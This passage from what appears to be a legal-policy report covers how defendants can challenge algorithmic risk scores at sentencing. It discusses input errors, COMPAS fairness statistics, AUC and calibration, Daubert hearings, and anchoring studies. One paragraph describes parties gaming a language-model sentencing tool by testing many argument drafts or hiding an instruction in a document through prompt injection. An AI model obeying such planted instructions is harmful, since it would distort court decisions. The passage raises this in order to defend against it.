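0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.13, or 13%

The score would then be based on a profile that probably fits no real person. A higher standard of proof, such as beyond reasonable doubt, would reduce this problem but also exclude many true entries. The choice of standard rarely matters for convictions and court dates, since a certified document usually settles them. It matters most for allegations that no court has tested, such as an informal report that someone broke a curfew.

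### How often the forms are wrong

Rudin and colleagues argue that mistakes are common, and point out that even a 1% error rate could put several wrong entries on almost every COMPAS form. The 1% is an illustration, not a measurement, and the conclusion goes too far. With 137 items and independent errors, the chance of at least one mistake is

1 − 0.99¹³⁷ ≈ 0.75

So three in four forms would contain at least one error, and about 40% would contain two or more. Many of those errors would be in answers that do not affect the risk score. At the same error rate, about 9% of assessments using the PSA's nine factors would contain an error. Short forms are easier to fill in correctly and to check.

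In data from Broward County, Florida, the researchers found people with long criminal records and very low risk scores for violence, including someone with 22 arrests who scored 1 out of 10. They believe such scores should be impossible unless staff entered information incorrectly or left it out. But the formula is secret, so they could not rule out other explanations.

Mistakes can also make a person look safer than they are. Rudin and colleagues describe a California case in which someone entered far too low a figure for a defendant's criminal history. The defendant was released before trial and murdered a bystander. The scoring system was simple, so a short form doesn't guarantee correct inputs either.

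Items that need judgment have a different problem, because two careful assessors can disagree without either making a slip. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) reports that two law graduates, asked which of two arguments was more likely to persuade a judge, agreed on 100 of 180 pairs. That is 56%, but guessing would produce about 50%, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.116. In another task, two assistants counted the separate arguments in 50 texts and gave the same count for only one text, apparently because one of them used a broader definition of an argument.

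Rating a prisoner's conduct is a different task, so these figures can't be applied to risk forms. But "notable disciplinary issues" is open to the same problem, since one evaluator may consider the past year and another the whole prison sentence. A definition such as "two or more infractions in the past 24 months" would let evaluators answer the item from the record. It would also keep an evaluator who remembers an expunged infraction from counting it under a general question.

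Using a language model as the assessor would not remove the disagreement. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (Lin, 2026) applied 880 combinations of model, prompt and scoring method to the same 189 interviews. The choice of model explained 30.0% of the variation in scores, while stable differences between the people interviewed explained only 10.5%. Even pairs of raters that were reasonably good at detecting depression disagreed about 40% of the people on average. If a model fills in a judgment item at court, the parties should be able to see how a second model scores the same interview.

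### Questionnaires and the right to silence

Some inputs are the defendant's own answers to questions. COMPAS includes a question about how hard the person finds it to get a job above the minimum wage, and Black Agenda Report quotes another about how many of their friends take illegal drugs. An honest answer could raise the score and lead to a harsher sentence.

American constitutional law offers some protection. In *Estelle v. Smith* (1981), a psychiatrist interviewed a defendant before trial and later testified at the death penalty hearing that the defendant was dangerous. The US Supreme Court found a violation because nobody had warned the defendant that he could stay silent and that his words could be used against him. In *Mitchell v. United States* (1999), the Court ruled that a sentencing judge may not hold a defendant's silence against him when deciding the facts of the crime. *Mitchell*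 does not clearly settle whether refusing to answer a question about friends may count against a defendant, because that question is not about the facts of the crime.

A form needs a rule for blank answers. Suppose the burglar's form added a point for having friends who use drugs. Counting a blank as "yes" would penalise silence directly. If a blank counted as "no", only people who admitted to having such friends would get the point. Leaving the item out would be fairer, but the published reconviction rates would no longer apply, because they describe people who answered every question.

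Declining to answer a question can also reveal the answer. If 40 of 100 defendants would truthfully answer "yes" to a question about their friends, and the other 60 all answer "no", every blank comes from one of the 40. A judge who sees a blank can then infer a "yes", even if the rules forbid it. Hiding blanks from the judge would help, and so would lawyers advising every client not to answer.

Keeping such questions out of risk scores would be simpler. The PSA already does this by relying only on records. Supervisors who need to know about drug use or housing could ask after sentencing, when the answer can no longer lengthen the sentence. Defendants would have less reason to lie, although the judge would have to choose conditions without that information.

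Placing the burden of proof on the authority also protects the defendant's right to stay silent. If the authority has to prove a curfew breach, the defendant can dispute it without saying where he was that night.

### When a language model reads the file

The burglar's form has four inputs, and his lawyer can check each one. If a court uses a language model to recommend a sentence from the case file, the input is all the text the model receives, including the order of the documents and the wording of the question. Even if every fact in that text is correct, the recommendation can still depend on how the text is written.

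Suttle and Lillis tested how much advocacy changes such models' decisions. They took 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges had disagreed. Four language models, acting as advocates, wrote 1,200 arguments. The researchers then gave 20 model configurations the facts and one argument from each side, and asked them to decide as a court would.

Because each advocate appeared on either side at random, a judge model that ignored the quality of advocacy would let each win about half the time. For any pair of advocates, the researchers measured the departure from that as

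p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

where m₁ and m₂ are the two advocates' wins and n is the number of trials. If one wins 60 trials out of 100, p is 0.10. On average, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge model. When the strongest faced the weakest, the range was 63% to just over 90%.

Swapping the order of the arguments also changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the steadiest model, this was little more than ordinary variation, since it departed from its usual answer in 8% to 11% of runs without any arguments. The 58% figure came from a small version of GPT-5 that had looked the least open to persuasion. It probably failed to distinguish strong arguments from weak ones, so a model's resistance to advocacy does not necessarily show independent judgment.

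Some of this persuasion may be legitimate. These were hard cases, and a fair hearing requires a court that good arguments can persuade. Weaker advocates did slightly better when they had the real lawyers' arguments, which suggests that legal content had some effect. But the two law graduates did not rate the advocate the models favoured least as the worst, so something else also influenced the models. The study did not cover sentencing, and newer models may be less easily swayed.

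Other experiments point to weaknesses unrelated to argument. *FramingQA* (2026) tested nine open models and found that rephrasing a question could change the answer even when the facts stayed the same. In *LLMs on Trial* (2025), describing the defender as non-binary instead of male lowered one model's predicted sentence by 1.8 months.

Language models can also be more consistent than people. *Judge AI* (2026) repeated an experiment originally run on human judges and found that the model followed precedent more accurately than the judges did. The model behaved much like law students who had taken the same test, so the paper leaves open whether following precedent more accurately made it a better judge. A model can apply a clear rule well, but its output can still be easily swayed where the law leaves room for argument, as it often does in sentencing.

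For a tool that uses a language model, the disclosed inputs should include the exact text given to the model, the instructions and the model version. The parties could also test the tool with edited facts. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) builds 8,000 altered criminal cases to check whether a model's predictions change when they legally should. A defence lawyer could do the same on a small scale by checking whether the prediction changes when the bail entry is removed, as it should, and stays the same when a sentence in the case description is only reworded.

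The safest text to give the model is the list of facts that the parties settled at stage 2, without either side's arguments. The model might then miss a legal point that a good advocate would have raised, but the judge will still read that advocate's argument. The court could run the model several times with the facts in different orders and disclose every result.

### Whether challenges invite gaming

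If defendants can see and dispute the inputs, they could learn how to get a lower score. Challenges to records carry little of this risk, because a defendant who proves that a conviction belongs to someone else makes the score more accurate. Interview answers are easier to slant, but defendants can do that even without a right to challenge the inputs.

Selective checking is a more serious problem. Suppose 10 forms in 100 give a point too many and 10 give a point too few. If only defendants check, they will correct the scores that are too high and keep quiet about those that are too low, so the scores will understate risk on average. The prosecutor therefore needs the same list and a duty to check it. Such a check might have caught the mistyped record in California.

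Language models give parties the most room to manipulate the prediction. A party with access to the same model could write twenty versions of its argument, run them all and file the one that produced the most favorable prediction. It could even hide an instruction to the model in a document, which is known as prompt injection. The other side can object to a hidden instruction if it finds one, but a well-tested argument contains no false fact to correct. Keeping the parties' arguments out of the model's input would remove that advantage, although the parties would probably fight harder over the wording of the agreed facts.

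## Challenging the output

Even if every entry on the form is correct, the result may deserve little weight. The burglar's 4 points are now right, for example, but his lawyer can still dispute what they mean. She will need studies of many people, because his own file cannot show whether the tool works.

| Objection | Question to ask | Evidence that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has validated the tool on this population | Whom did the researchers follow, where and when? | A follow-up study of people from the local courts |
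| The tool predicts poorly | How often does someone who reoffends get a higher score than someone who does not? | The AUC, a measure of ranking, from an independent study |
| The label overstates the risk | What share of people with this label reoffended? | The observed rate for each band |
| Error rates differ between groups | Among people who did not reoffend, what share of each group had a high rating? | Counts of ratings and outcomes for each group |
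| Developers built the tool for another purpose | Which decision did they design it for? | The manual and the developer's guidance |

### Whether the tool works on this population

A tool that forecasts well in one place can fail in another because arrest rates and defendants differ. *Algorithms and Recidivism* (Scaria, Subramanian and colleagues, 2024) reviews 126 papers, several of which raise this problem.

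A tool may have little evidence behind it. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* cites a 2013 review by Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh of 19 tools, which found that the validity of most had been examined in only one or two American studies, often by the tool's own developers. There is more research now, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi concluded in 2026 that it still does not establish which tools forecast most reliably, or how a tool would perform outside the setting where it was studied.

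A study can also mislead because researchers can observe new offences only among people the courts released. If judges detain those who seem most dangerous for reasons the form does not record, the people left in the study are safer than detained people with the same score, and the study understates the risk for the whole group with that score. A prosecutor could fairly raise this against a local study that favours the defence.

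Dyevre and Shahvaroughi have more confidence in studies of missed court dates than in studies of rearrest, because the number of arrests depends partly on police resources. The records also contain mistakes. ProPublica linked COMPAS scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and estimated from a sample of 400 cases that 3.75% had errors.

Few defendants could produce a validation study themselves, as the Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Special Order for Access to Juvenile Records by Evident Charge* illustrates. The contractor the court had hired to validate a risk tool for juvenile intake needed access to confidential case files.

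The Supreme Court of Canada has made the authority that uses a tool responsible for checking it. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, objected that the federal prison service had assessed him with five psychological and risk tools that nobody had shown to work for Indigenous people. The service had known about this concern for years but had not resolved it. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the court held that the service had breached its statutory duty to take all reasonable steps to keep its information about offenders accurate.

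Ewert did not have to prove that the tools were biased, and the court did not find that they were. The ruling could therefore help a defendant who can show only that nobody has done the necessary study. But it rests on a statute about prisons, not on sentencing law. Ewert's constitutional claims failed, and his remedy was a declaration that the service had broken the law.

### How well the tool ranks people

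The share of correct predictions is a poor guide to a tool's quality. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that if fewer than 5% of people reoffend, a tool that rates everybody low-risk is right more than 95% of the time.

Researchers therefore usually report the AUC ("area under the curve"). It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not, with a tie counting as half. Suppose five people took the burglar's form. The two who reoffended had scored 5 and 2, and the three who did not had scored 4, 2 and 1, which makes six pairs to compare. The person with 5 points scored higher than all three who did not reoffend. The person with 2 scored higher than one of them, tied with one and scored lower than one.

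AUC = (3 + 1.5) / 6 = 0.75

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and an AUC of 1 is a perfect ranking. In the research that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, had AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. Nine sentencing tools ranged from 0.42 to 0.82, but the range narrowed to between 0.57 and 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people. A lawyer who sees an unusually high or low figure should therefore check the size of the study first.

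ProPublica calculated a closely related measure for COMPAS in Broward County and got 0.664 for the scores from 1 to 10. Northpointe's own study had found 0.68. Northpointe cites a rule of thumb under which 0.70 is satisfactory and 0.60 to 0.70 is low to moderate, so COMPAS fell short of satisfactory in both studies.

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) compares two defendants. Brisha Borden, 18, took a child's bicycle and scored 8. Vernon Prater, 41, a convicted armed robber, shoplifted tools and scored 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges and Prater was in prison for a large theft. When one defendant reoffends and another doesn't, an AUC of 0.66 implies that the tool ranks them wrongly roughly a third of the time. A reporter with thousands of cases will therefore find many like this one, so the AUC is better evidence against the tool than the anecdote.

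However, the AUC measures only the order of the scores. If the burglar's form showed a risk of 60% wherever it now shows 30%, and 100% wherever it now shows 50%, its AUC would not change. A tool can therefore rank people fairly well while greatly overestimating how dangerous they are.

A low AUC is a reason to give a score little weight, but it doesn't show that the judge would forecast better alone. The evidence on that is mixed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues in which judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% risk. They also describe a 2025 study by Ben-Michael and colleagues in which the PSA's recommendations on cash bail produced more errors than judges' unaided decisions, and in particular wrongly treated more people as likely reoffenders. Because that study tested recommendations, some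 of the harshness may have come from local policy and not from the forecast.

### What the label hides

Even if a tool ranks defendants well by risk, its labels can mislead. In Broward County, 61.2% of men with a high COMPAS score reoffended within two years, but only 47.5% of women with a high score did. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, which the county did not use. A lawyer for a woman labeled "high" risk could have argued that the label overstated the woman's risk and that a better test existed.

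The gap between the risk label and the actual rate of reoffending is wider for violent crime. Angwin and colleagues report that only 20% of the people COMPAS predicted would commit violent crimes went on to do so. A judge who knew that figure might treat a defendant quite differently than a judge who had read only a warning about violence.

The evidence to ask for is calibration, the match between the stated risk and what happened. A common summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the gap between stated and observed rates across the bands, weighted by the number of people in each. Suppose the burglar's local validation study covered 1,000 people:

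| Band | People | Stated rate | Observed rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 | 15% | 14% | 1 point |
| Medium | 400 | 30% | 23% | 7 points |
| High | 100 | 50% | 48% | 2 points |

error = (0.5 × 1) + (0.4 × 7) + (0.1 × 2) = 3.5 points

The average error is 3.5 points, but it is twice as large in the medium band, where the burglar falls. His lawyer should ask for the rate in each band, because a summary can hide the rate for his. She may get neither the summary nor the separate rates, since Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that very few validation studies report any calibration measures.

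If the data exist, the judge can easily address this objection by ignoring the label and using the observed rate, as the judge in the burglary case did.

### The COMPAS fairness dispute

ProPublica also compared COMPAS's errors for Black and white defendants in Broward County. It followed 7,214 people for two years and treated every rating above "low" as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

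| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Did not reoffend, but had a higher-risk rating (false positives) | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffended, but had a low rating (false negatives) | 28% | 48% |
| Had a higher-risk rating and did reoffend | 63% | 59% |

The second and third rows support ProPublica's charge of bias. Northpointe's defence relies on the last row, which shows that roughly six in ten people rated higher-risk reoffended in each group, so the rating meant about the same thing for both. The two measures are easy to confuse, and Scaria and colleagues attribute each to the wrong side.

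Both sets of figures can be correct because the groups have different base rates, the share of each group that reoffends. Suppose a tool assesses two groups of 1,000 people each. In both groups, it labels 60% of the reoffenders high-risk, and 60% of the people it labels high-risk reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| High-risk label, reoffend | 300 | 180 |
| High-risk label, do not reoffend | 200 | 120 |
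| Share of labelled people who reoffend | 300/500 = 60% | 180/300 = 60% |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 = 17% |

Labelled people reoffend at the same rate in both groups, yet a person who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be labelled in Group A. Raising Group B's false positive rate to 40% would mean wrongly labelling 280 people instead of 120. Only 180 of the 460 labelled people in Group B, or 39%, would then reoffend, so the label would no longer mean the same thing in both groups.

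The general relationship is

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × c

where p is the base rate, v is the share of labelled people who reoffend, and c is the share of reoffenders who get the label. If v and c are equal for two groups but p is not, the false positive rates must differ. The exceptions are of little practical use, such as a tool that never makes a mistake or one that labels nobody.

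The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much of the COMPAS gap comes from base rates. The false positive rate was 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. If v and c had been the same for white defendants as for Black defendants, the white rate would have been about 27%, so most of the gap would have remained.

COMPAS may still be unfair, because the base rates come from criminal records, which uneven policing can distort. A tool could then look equally well calibrated for both groups while overstating the true risk for one.

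*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica's data was also flawed. A mistake in how the journalists built the dataset raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The figures in the last row of the COMPAS table are therefore probably too high, but the mistake had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, on which ProPublica based its charge.

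Research on other tools is divided. ProPublica cites a 2006 study in which the LSI-R, the questionnaire in the Kansas case, wrongly classified 42.7% of African American men as high-risk, compared with 27.7% of white men. It also cites a 2016 study of about 34,000 federal offenders, in which Black offenders had higher average scores but the researchers did not attribute the difference to bias. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that pretrial tools generally predicted about equally well across racial groups, although three of 11 studies found lower validity for defendants of colour. They caution that most such studies check what a label means in each group and do not compare error rates, and that comparing error rates might lead to a different conclusion.

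For a judge with one defendant, the share of people with the same label who reoffend is more useful than the false positive rate, because nobody yet knows whether this defendant will reoffend. The false positive rate matters more to the officials who decide whether to use a tool and where to set its thresholds. They have to choose which of the two figures to equalize across groups, since better software cannot equalize both.

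A defendant in the United States would also struggle to base a constitutional claim on unequal error rates. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites *Washington v. Davis* (1976), in which the Supreme Court held that a disproportionate effect on one race is relevant but does not by itself make a law unconstitutional. The error rates are probably more useful as an argument for giving the score less weight.

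### Tools built for another purpose

A tool may be accurate enough for one decision and not for another. Suppose half of the people with a high rating reoffend. If a probation service uses the rating to schedule extra meetings, 50 of every 100 people with that rating attend meetings they did not need. If a judge uses it to choose prison, the judge imprisons 50 people who would not have reoffended, which is a far greater harm at the same error rate. This is why it mattered in *Loomis* that the developer had designed COMPAS for the corrections department.

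In *Malenchik*, an Indiana trial judge had referred to the defendant's results on the LSI-R and on a screening test for substance abuse. The state argued in *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* that the LSI-R was widely accepted as valid and reliable, and that courts could use it within its proper purposes and limits. Indiana's highest court allowed the tools but held that the scores are not intended to serve as aggravating or mitigating circumstances, the facts that make a sentence harsher or more lenient, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *The IBA’s Criminal Justice and Appellate Sections File Amicus Brief*.

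The limit applies to both sides. In a companion case, *J.S. v. State*, the court found no error where the judge had disregarded a defendant's LSI-R score (Indiana Office of Court Services, 2010). The score is meant to help the judge weigh other evidence and design a sentence suited to the individual.

A defendant in Indiana can therefore object to how a judge used a score without proving that the score is wrong, which costs much less than a statistical challenge. But the permitted use is hard to tell from the forbidden one. A judge who adds a year of supervision because of a high score can describe this as designing a suitable sentence, while the defendant experiences it as a harsher one. The judge's written reasons would have to state what the score changed.

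### What a group rate shows about one person

Even if the tool passes all these tests and the medium band's rate really is 30%, some critics would object that the figure describes a group, while the court is sentencing an individual. Scaria and colleagues count 11 papers that raise this concern, and two of the writers they cite call the use of group data patently unfair.

A 30% rate means that about 30 of every 100 people with that rating will reoffend. It does not identify which 30. Nor does it mean that each of them has the same risk. Imagine that 40 of the 100 have steady work and 60 do not, and that the reoffending rates are 15% and 40%:

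(40 × 0.15) + (60 × 0.40) = 6 + 24 = 30

The band's 30% rate is exactly right, but neither subgroup has that rate. The burglar, who has an apprenticeship, could truthfully say that 30% is too high for people like him without disputing the validation study. His lawyer would still be replacing one group rate with another, and she could keep dividing the group until too few people remained to calculate a rate.

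More data cannot remove the uncertainty about one person. The formula that gave a margin of about 4 points for 400 local people gives nonsense for a single one:

0.30 ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70/1) ≈ 0.30 ± 0.90

That range runs from below zero to above 100%, which shows only that one person's outcome is far too little data for estimating a rate. Critics could take it as proof that the 30% is meaningless for an individual. But the 30% is still a reasonable estimate when the court knows nothing about the person beyond the score, and a judge who knows more should adjust it.

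The objection is much stronger when it concerns punishment. If a judge imprisons all 100 people to prevent the offences of 30, the other 70 go to prison for crimes they would not have committed. A more accurate rate would change those numbers but would not justify giving a man a longer sentence because other people with similar records reoffended. A group rate is easier to defend at a bail hearing, where the court has to estimate the future anyway, or for a light measure such as a reminder about a court date.

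### The reliability test that rarely reaches sentencing

American law already has a procedure for testing the science behind a tool. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony at trial, and about half of the states have adopted the same or a similar rule. The federal rule incorporates the Supreme Court's test from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), which requires judges to assess whether an expert's method is reliable. They can consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether it has appeared in peer-reviewed journals, its error rate, the standards that control its use, and how widely scientists accept it. Under Rule 702, judges also assess whether the expert applied the method reliably to the case.

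*Junk Science at Sentencing* (Sinha, 2021) describes a case that shows how the test can apply to a risk tool. In 2018, a prosecutor in Washington, D.C., stopped supporting probation for a 17-year-old known as T.K. after a SAVRY, a structured assessment of violence risk in young people, rated him high-risk. He may well be the juvenile "D" whose plea deal fell through in the same way.

T.K.'s lawyers argued that the SAVRY could not reliably predict violence and that, even if it could, the evaluator had misapplied it. An evaluator using the SAVRY rates 24 risk factors as low, moderate or high and then gives an overall rating. T.K.'s evaluator had counted some behaviour under more than one factor. The defence said that she had also miscounted the elevated factors and that her own data supported a rating of moderate at most.

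The judge noted that Rule 702 does not apply at sentencing but held a hearing anyway. After a defence expert testified, he found that the evaluator's data did not support her conclusion and decided not to rely on the assessment.

The AI Now Institute's *Litigating Algorithms* (2018) gives a broader account of what appears to be the same case. It reports that the defence found only two studies of the tool's validity, one 20 years old and the other an unpublished master's thesis, and that the judge ruled the tool was not sufficiently validated to be admissible. Sinha's narrower account is probably more reliable on what the judge decided, because she cites the court's order directly. A finding that nobody has validated the SAVRY would cast doubt on every score, including those of later defendants, whereas a finding that one evaluator made mistakes leaves the tool in use.

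T.K. was lucky with his judge and had unusually well-resourced lawyers. Under *Williams v. New York* (1949), most defendants have no right to such a hearing. In that case, a trial judge relied on a probation report to sentence Samuel Williams to death, although the jury had declined to impose that penalty. The Supreme Court upheld the sentence, reasoning that judges need wide-ranging information to fit the punishment to the individual and that due process does not require the rules of evidence at sentencing. Later courts have read the decision as requiring only that the information be minimally reliable.

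The reasoning in *Williams* makes sense for an employer's letter, which a judge can weigh without help, but it is less convincing for a risk score, because a judge cannot tell from the number whether anyone has validated it. Most defendants plead guilty and so never reach a trial, where Rule 702 would protect them.

*An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence for Federal Judges* (Baker, Hobart and Mittelsteadt, 2023) recommends that judges ask how often an AI system reaches a wrong result and whether it is as accurate in real use as in testing. This guidance does not give the defendant a right to an answer.

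Sinha would extend Rule 702 to sentencing, but only for scientific evidence that supports a harsher punishment, so defendants could still present untested evidence in mitigation. She accepts that the rule has often failed to keep weak forensic science out of trials, and that judges have been more lenient with prosecutors' experts than with defendants'. She argues that imperfect screening is still better than none, and that lawyers and judges already know how to apply the rule.

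The one-sided rule has a particular problem with risk scores. If the probation service scores everyone, and a court excludes an unreliable tool only when the score is high, a judge who sees no score can guess that it was high. The court would also be treating the same tool as too unreliable to lengthen one person's sentence but acceptable for shortening another's. Sinha responds that a wrong high score can cost someone years of liberty, while a wrong low score does the state no comparable harm. That is a good reason to let defendants present their own experts. But when the court's own staff score every defendant, it seems fairer to test the tool once and apply the result to both sides, even though some defendants would lose a low score that might have helped them.

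## Whether the judge should form a view before seeing the output

Staged review keeps the output sealed until the judge has recorded a provisional view. The main reason is anchoring, in which a number seen first pulls a later estimate toward it. A judge who reads "50%" before thinking about the burglar may settle nearer to 50% than the evidence warrants. The recorded view should also show how far the tool moved the judge, and it gives everyone something to compare with the output. Most of the evidence on these points is about people who are not judges, and some of it contradicts the argument.

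### How strong the pull is

Anchoring in general is well established. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis, pooled 2,601 effect sizes and found a large average effect of 0.825 standard deviations. The effect remained large after a correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results. But results varied between experiments far more than chance would explain, and numbers that people just happened to see had a smaller effect or none.

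The best-known legal example of anchoring is a 2006 experiment by Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack, in which legal professionals threw loaded dice before sentencing a shoplifter. Those who rolled a high number gave eight months on average, compared with five for those who rolled a low one. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list other experiments that found anchoring in judges or jurors. Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues pooled the legal research in 2021 and warned that anchoring could make rulings biased or erratic, though its strength may depend on several factors. Anchoring therefore probably affects judges too, but a pooled result can't show that the dice experiment would replicate.

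Unlike a dice roll, a risk score contains some information about the defendant. A judge who moves towards the score may be correcting a poor estimate, so movement alone does not prove bias. But people also follow wrong scores. In one online experiment, lay people rated real Florida defendants after seeing COMPAS scores that researchers had shifted by up to three points. Their ratings averaged 5.96 out of 10 with the raised scores and 3.88 with the lowered ones. Everyone saw the score before answering, so the experiment cannot show whether answering first would have protected them.

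### Experiments that changed the order

Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested this with lay people who predicted whether released defendants would miss court or be rearrested before trial. Two hundred participants saw a tool's forecast together with the defendant's profile. Another 186 made their own prediction first, then saw the forecast and could revise. The researchers scored each prediction as

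score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the defendant missed court or was rearrested and 0 otherwise. A prediction of 30% for someone who did neither scores 0.91. People who answered first averaged 0.782, against 0.774 for those who saw the forecast at once, a difference of only 0.03 standard deviations. The tool alone scored 0.803.

The order may matter more for fairness. Participants tended to rate Black defendants as riskier, and white defendants as less risky, than the tool did. The gap was 2.3 percentage points among people who saw the forecast immediately and 0.6 among those who gave their own answer before seeing it.

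Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, ran a similar comparison with 531 lay people. They expected to find anchoring, but participants who saw the tool's estimate at once ended up further from it, by 16.1 percentage points on average, than those who made their own prediction first, who ended up 13.3 points away. Accuracy was almost identical, at 57.4% and 57.6% respectively. However, the median time per case was ten seconds, and an estimate may have a different effect on someone who has studied a full file.

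In Green and Chen's experiment, too, answering first may have improved people's predictions because it led them to follow the tool more. Across the different ways of presenting the forecast, participants predicted better the more often they matched it, and the group that answered first predicted best. Writing down a view first does not seem to protect lay people from the tool's influence.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied medical experts, 19 veterinary radiologists who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw an AI system's answers together with the image, and eight gave a provisional diagnosis before seeing them. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%, as anchoring would predict. For findings that needed urgent care, the figures were 67% and 65%, so the experts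 seem to have anchored less where a mistake mattered most.

The eight participants who answered before seeing the AI's output revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers. When they had disagreed with the AI, they changed their answer about 5% of the time, although the AI was more accurate (94%, against 90% for their final answers). The extra step did not measurably slow them down.

Whether this reluctance does harm depends on how good the tool is. The researchers also looked separately at findings on which they expected radiologists to agree. When the AI was right about these, people who answered first were 2 points less accurate than the others (94% against 96%). When it was wrong, they were 4 points more accurate (66% against 62%). If a is the share of cases in which a tool is right, answering first is better when

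4 × (1 − a) > 2 × a, which means a < 2/3

An AI that is right 94% of the time is well above that threshold, so it would be better to show its answers at once. The rearrest tool in the 2021 experiment was right about 66% of the time, almost exactly the break-even point. This is a rough illustration, because the 4-point gain has a wide margin of error and sentencing is a very different task. But it suggests that forming a provisional view first loses less accuracy with today's risk tools than with a highly accurate one.

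### Whether judges would cling to what they wrote

The radiologists were giving yes-or-no answers, which may be harder to revise than percentages. Participants in Fogliato and colleagues' 2021 experiment gave both. After seeing the tool's estimate, they moved their percentages 37% of the way towards it on average, but changed their yes-or-no predictions in only 10.2% of cases. Agreement with the tool rose from 61.7% to 65.4%. One reason may be that they saw the tool's percentage but not a yes-or-no forecast.

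A provisional view should therefore state the risk as a number, separately from the proposed sentence, so that the judge can lower the estimate without appearing to abandon the sentence. The judge in the burglary case wrote both "about one in three" and "eighteen months of supervision".

Separating the risk forecast from the sentence also reflects how courts decide. In the Pennsylvania data behind the 2021 experiment, 47% of people charged with drug felonies and 45% of those charged with drug misdemeanours were later rearrested. Yet judges had imprisoned 68% of those charged with felonies and 21% of those charged with misdemeanours. A judge who keeps the same sentence after seeing a lower risk score may be responding to the seriousness of the offence rather than holding to an earlier forecast.

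Unlike the participants, judges have a motive to be consistent, because an appeal court may read what they write. The experiments cannot measure how strong that motive is.

### What a recorded view can reveal

With a first estimate on file, anyone can calculate how far the judge moved towards the score:

influence = (final estimate − first estimate) / (score − first estimate)

Suppose nobody had corrected the burglar's bail entry, so the form returned 50%. If the judge had first written 33% and ended at 42%, they would have moved 9 of the 17 percentage points towards the wrong score, an influence of about 0.53.

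Judges' own accounts of how a tool influenced them are a poor substitute for a view recorded before they see its output. In the 2021 experiment, people who saw the tool's estimate immediately reported revising their own estimates because of it in 36% of cases, compared with 59% for those who gave an estimate first. The researchers suggest that answering first made people more aware of the tool's influence.

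Two judges interviewed for *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* said they focused mainly on the details of the case, but also described deferring to the PSA. One deferred when the scores were very low or very high, and the other deferred for consistency when the recommendation was close to their own view. A judge who has read a score and sincerely promises to ignore it may therefore still be influenced by it, which is a good reason to seal the score instead of relying on the promise.

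The calculation includes the effect of everything that happens between the two estimates, including the lawyers' objections to the output. A second note by the judge, made as soon as the clerk opens the file, would separate the effect of the output from the effect of the arguments.

The first estimate may also become less independent over time. Green and Chen found that people who saw a forecast after each of their own predictions made better first predictions than people who never saw the tool (0.772 against 0.750), apparently because they learned from it. This helps accuracy, but a judge who has opened hundreds of sealed scores may start to weigh factors as the tool does and repeat its mistakes.

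An independent view helps only if the judge can tell when to keep it. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, reanalysed the predictions of Green and Chen's participants who had made their own prediction before seeing the tool's. In 36% of cases, the person's first prediction was more accurate than the tool's. In about a third of those cases, the person then made their prediction less accurate. The judge therefore needs the parties' objections and local validation data, as well as the comparison between their own view and the tool's output.

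Changing when the judge sees the output would not remove all of its influence. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) cites research by Albright on real bail decisions, in which recommendations changed judges' attitudes to risk. One possible reason is that a judge who releases someone against a tool's advice may expect harsher criticism if that person commits a crime. Writing down "release" before seeing the advice does not remove that worry.

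### What eight judges made of counterfactual explanations

The interview study also tested how judges respond to new information about a tool after they have made a decision. The eight participants were sitting judges in two American states who already used the PSA at work and had an average of 16.4 years on the bench. They thought aloud while deciding whether to release invented defendants based on real cases from Iowa. Each judge saw the PSA's recommendation, made a decision, and then saw a counterfactual explanation, which listed single changes to the defendant's record that would make the recommendation stricter or more lenient.

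The judges initially misread the hypothetical changes as real ones. When an explanation reduced a defendant's missed hearings from two to one, a judge took this as a correction to the defendant's record. Others were confused when the list included changes in both directions, and asked which ones applied to the defendant. The researchers gave the last four judges more training, with examples of how to use the explanations, but the results were the same.

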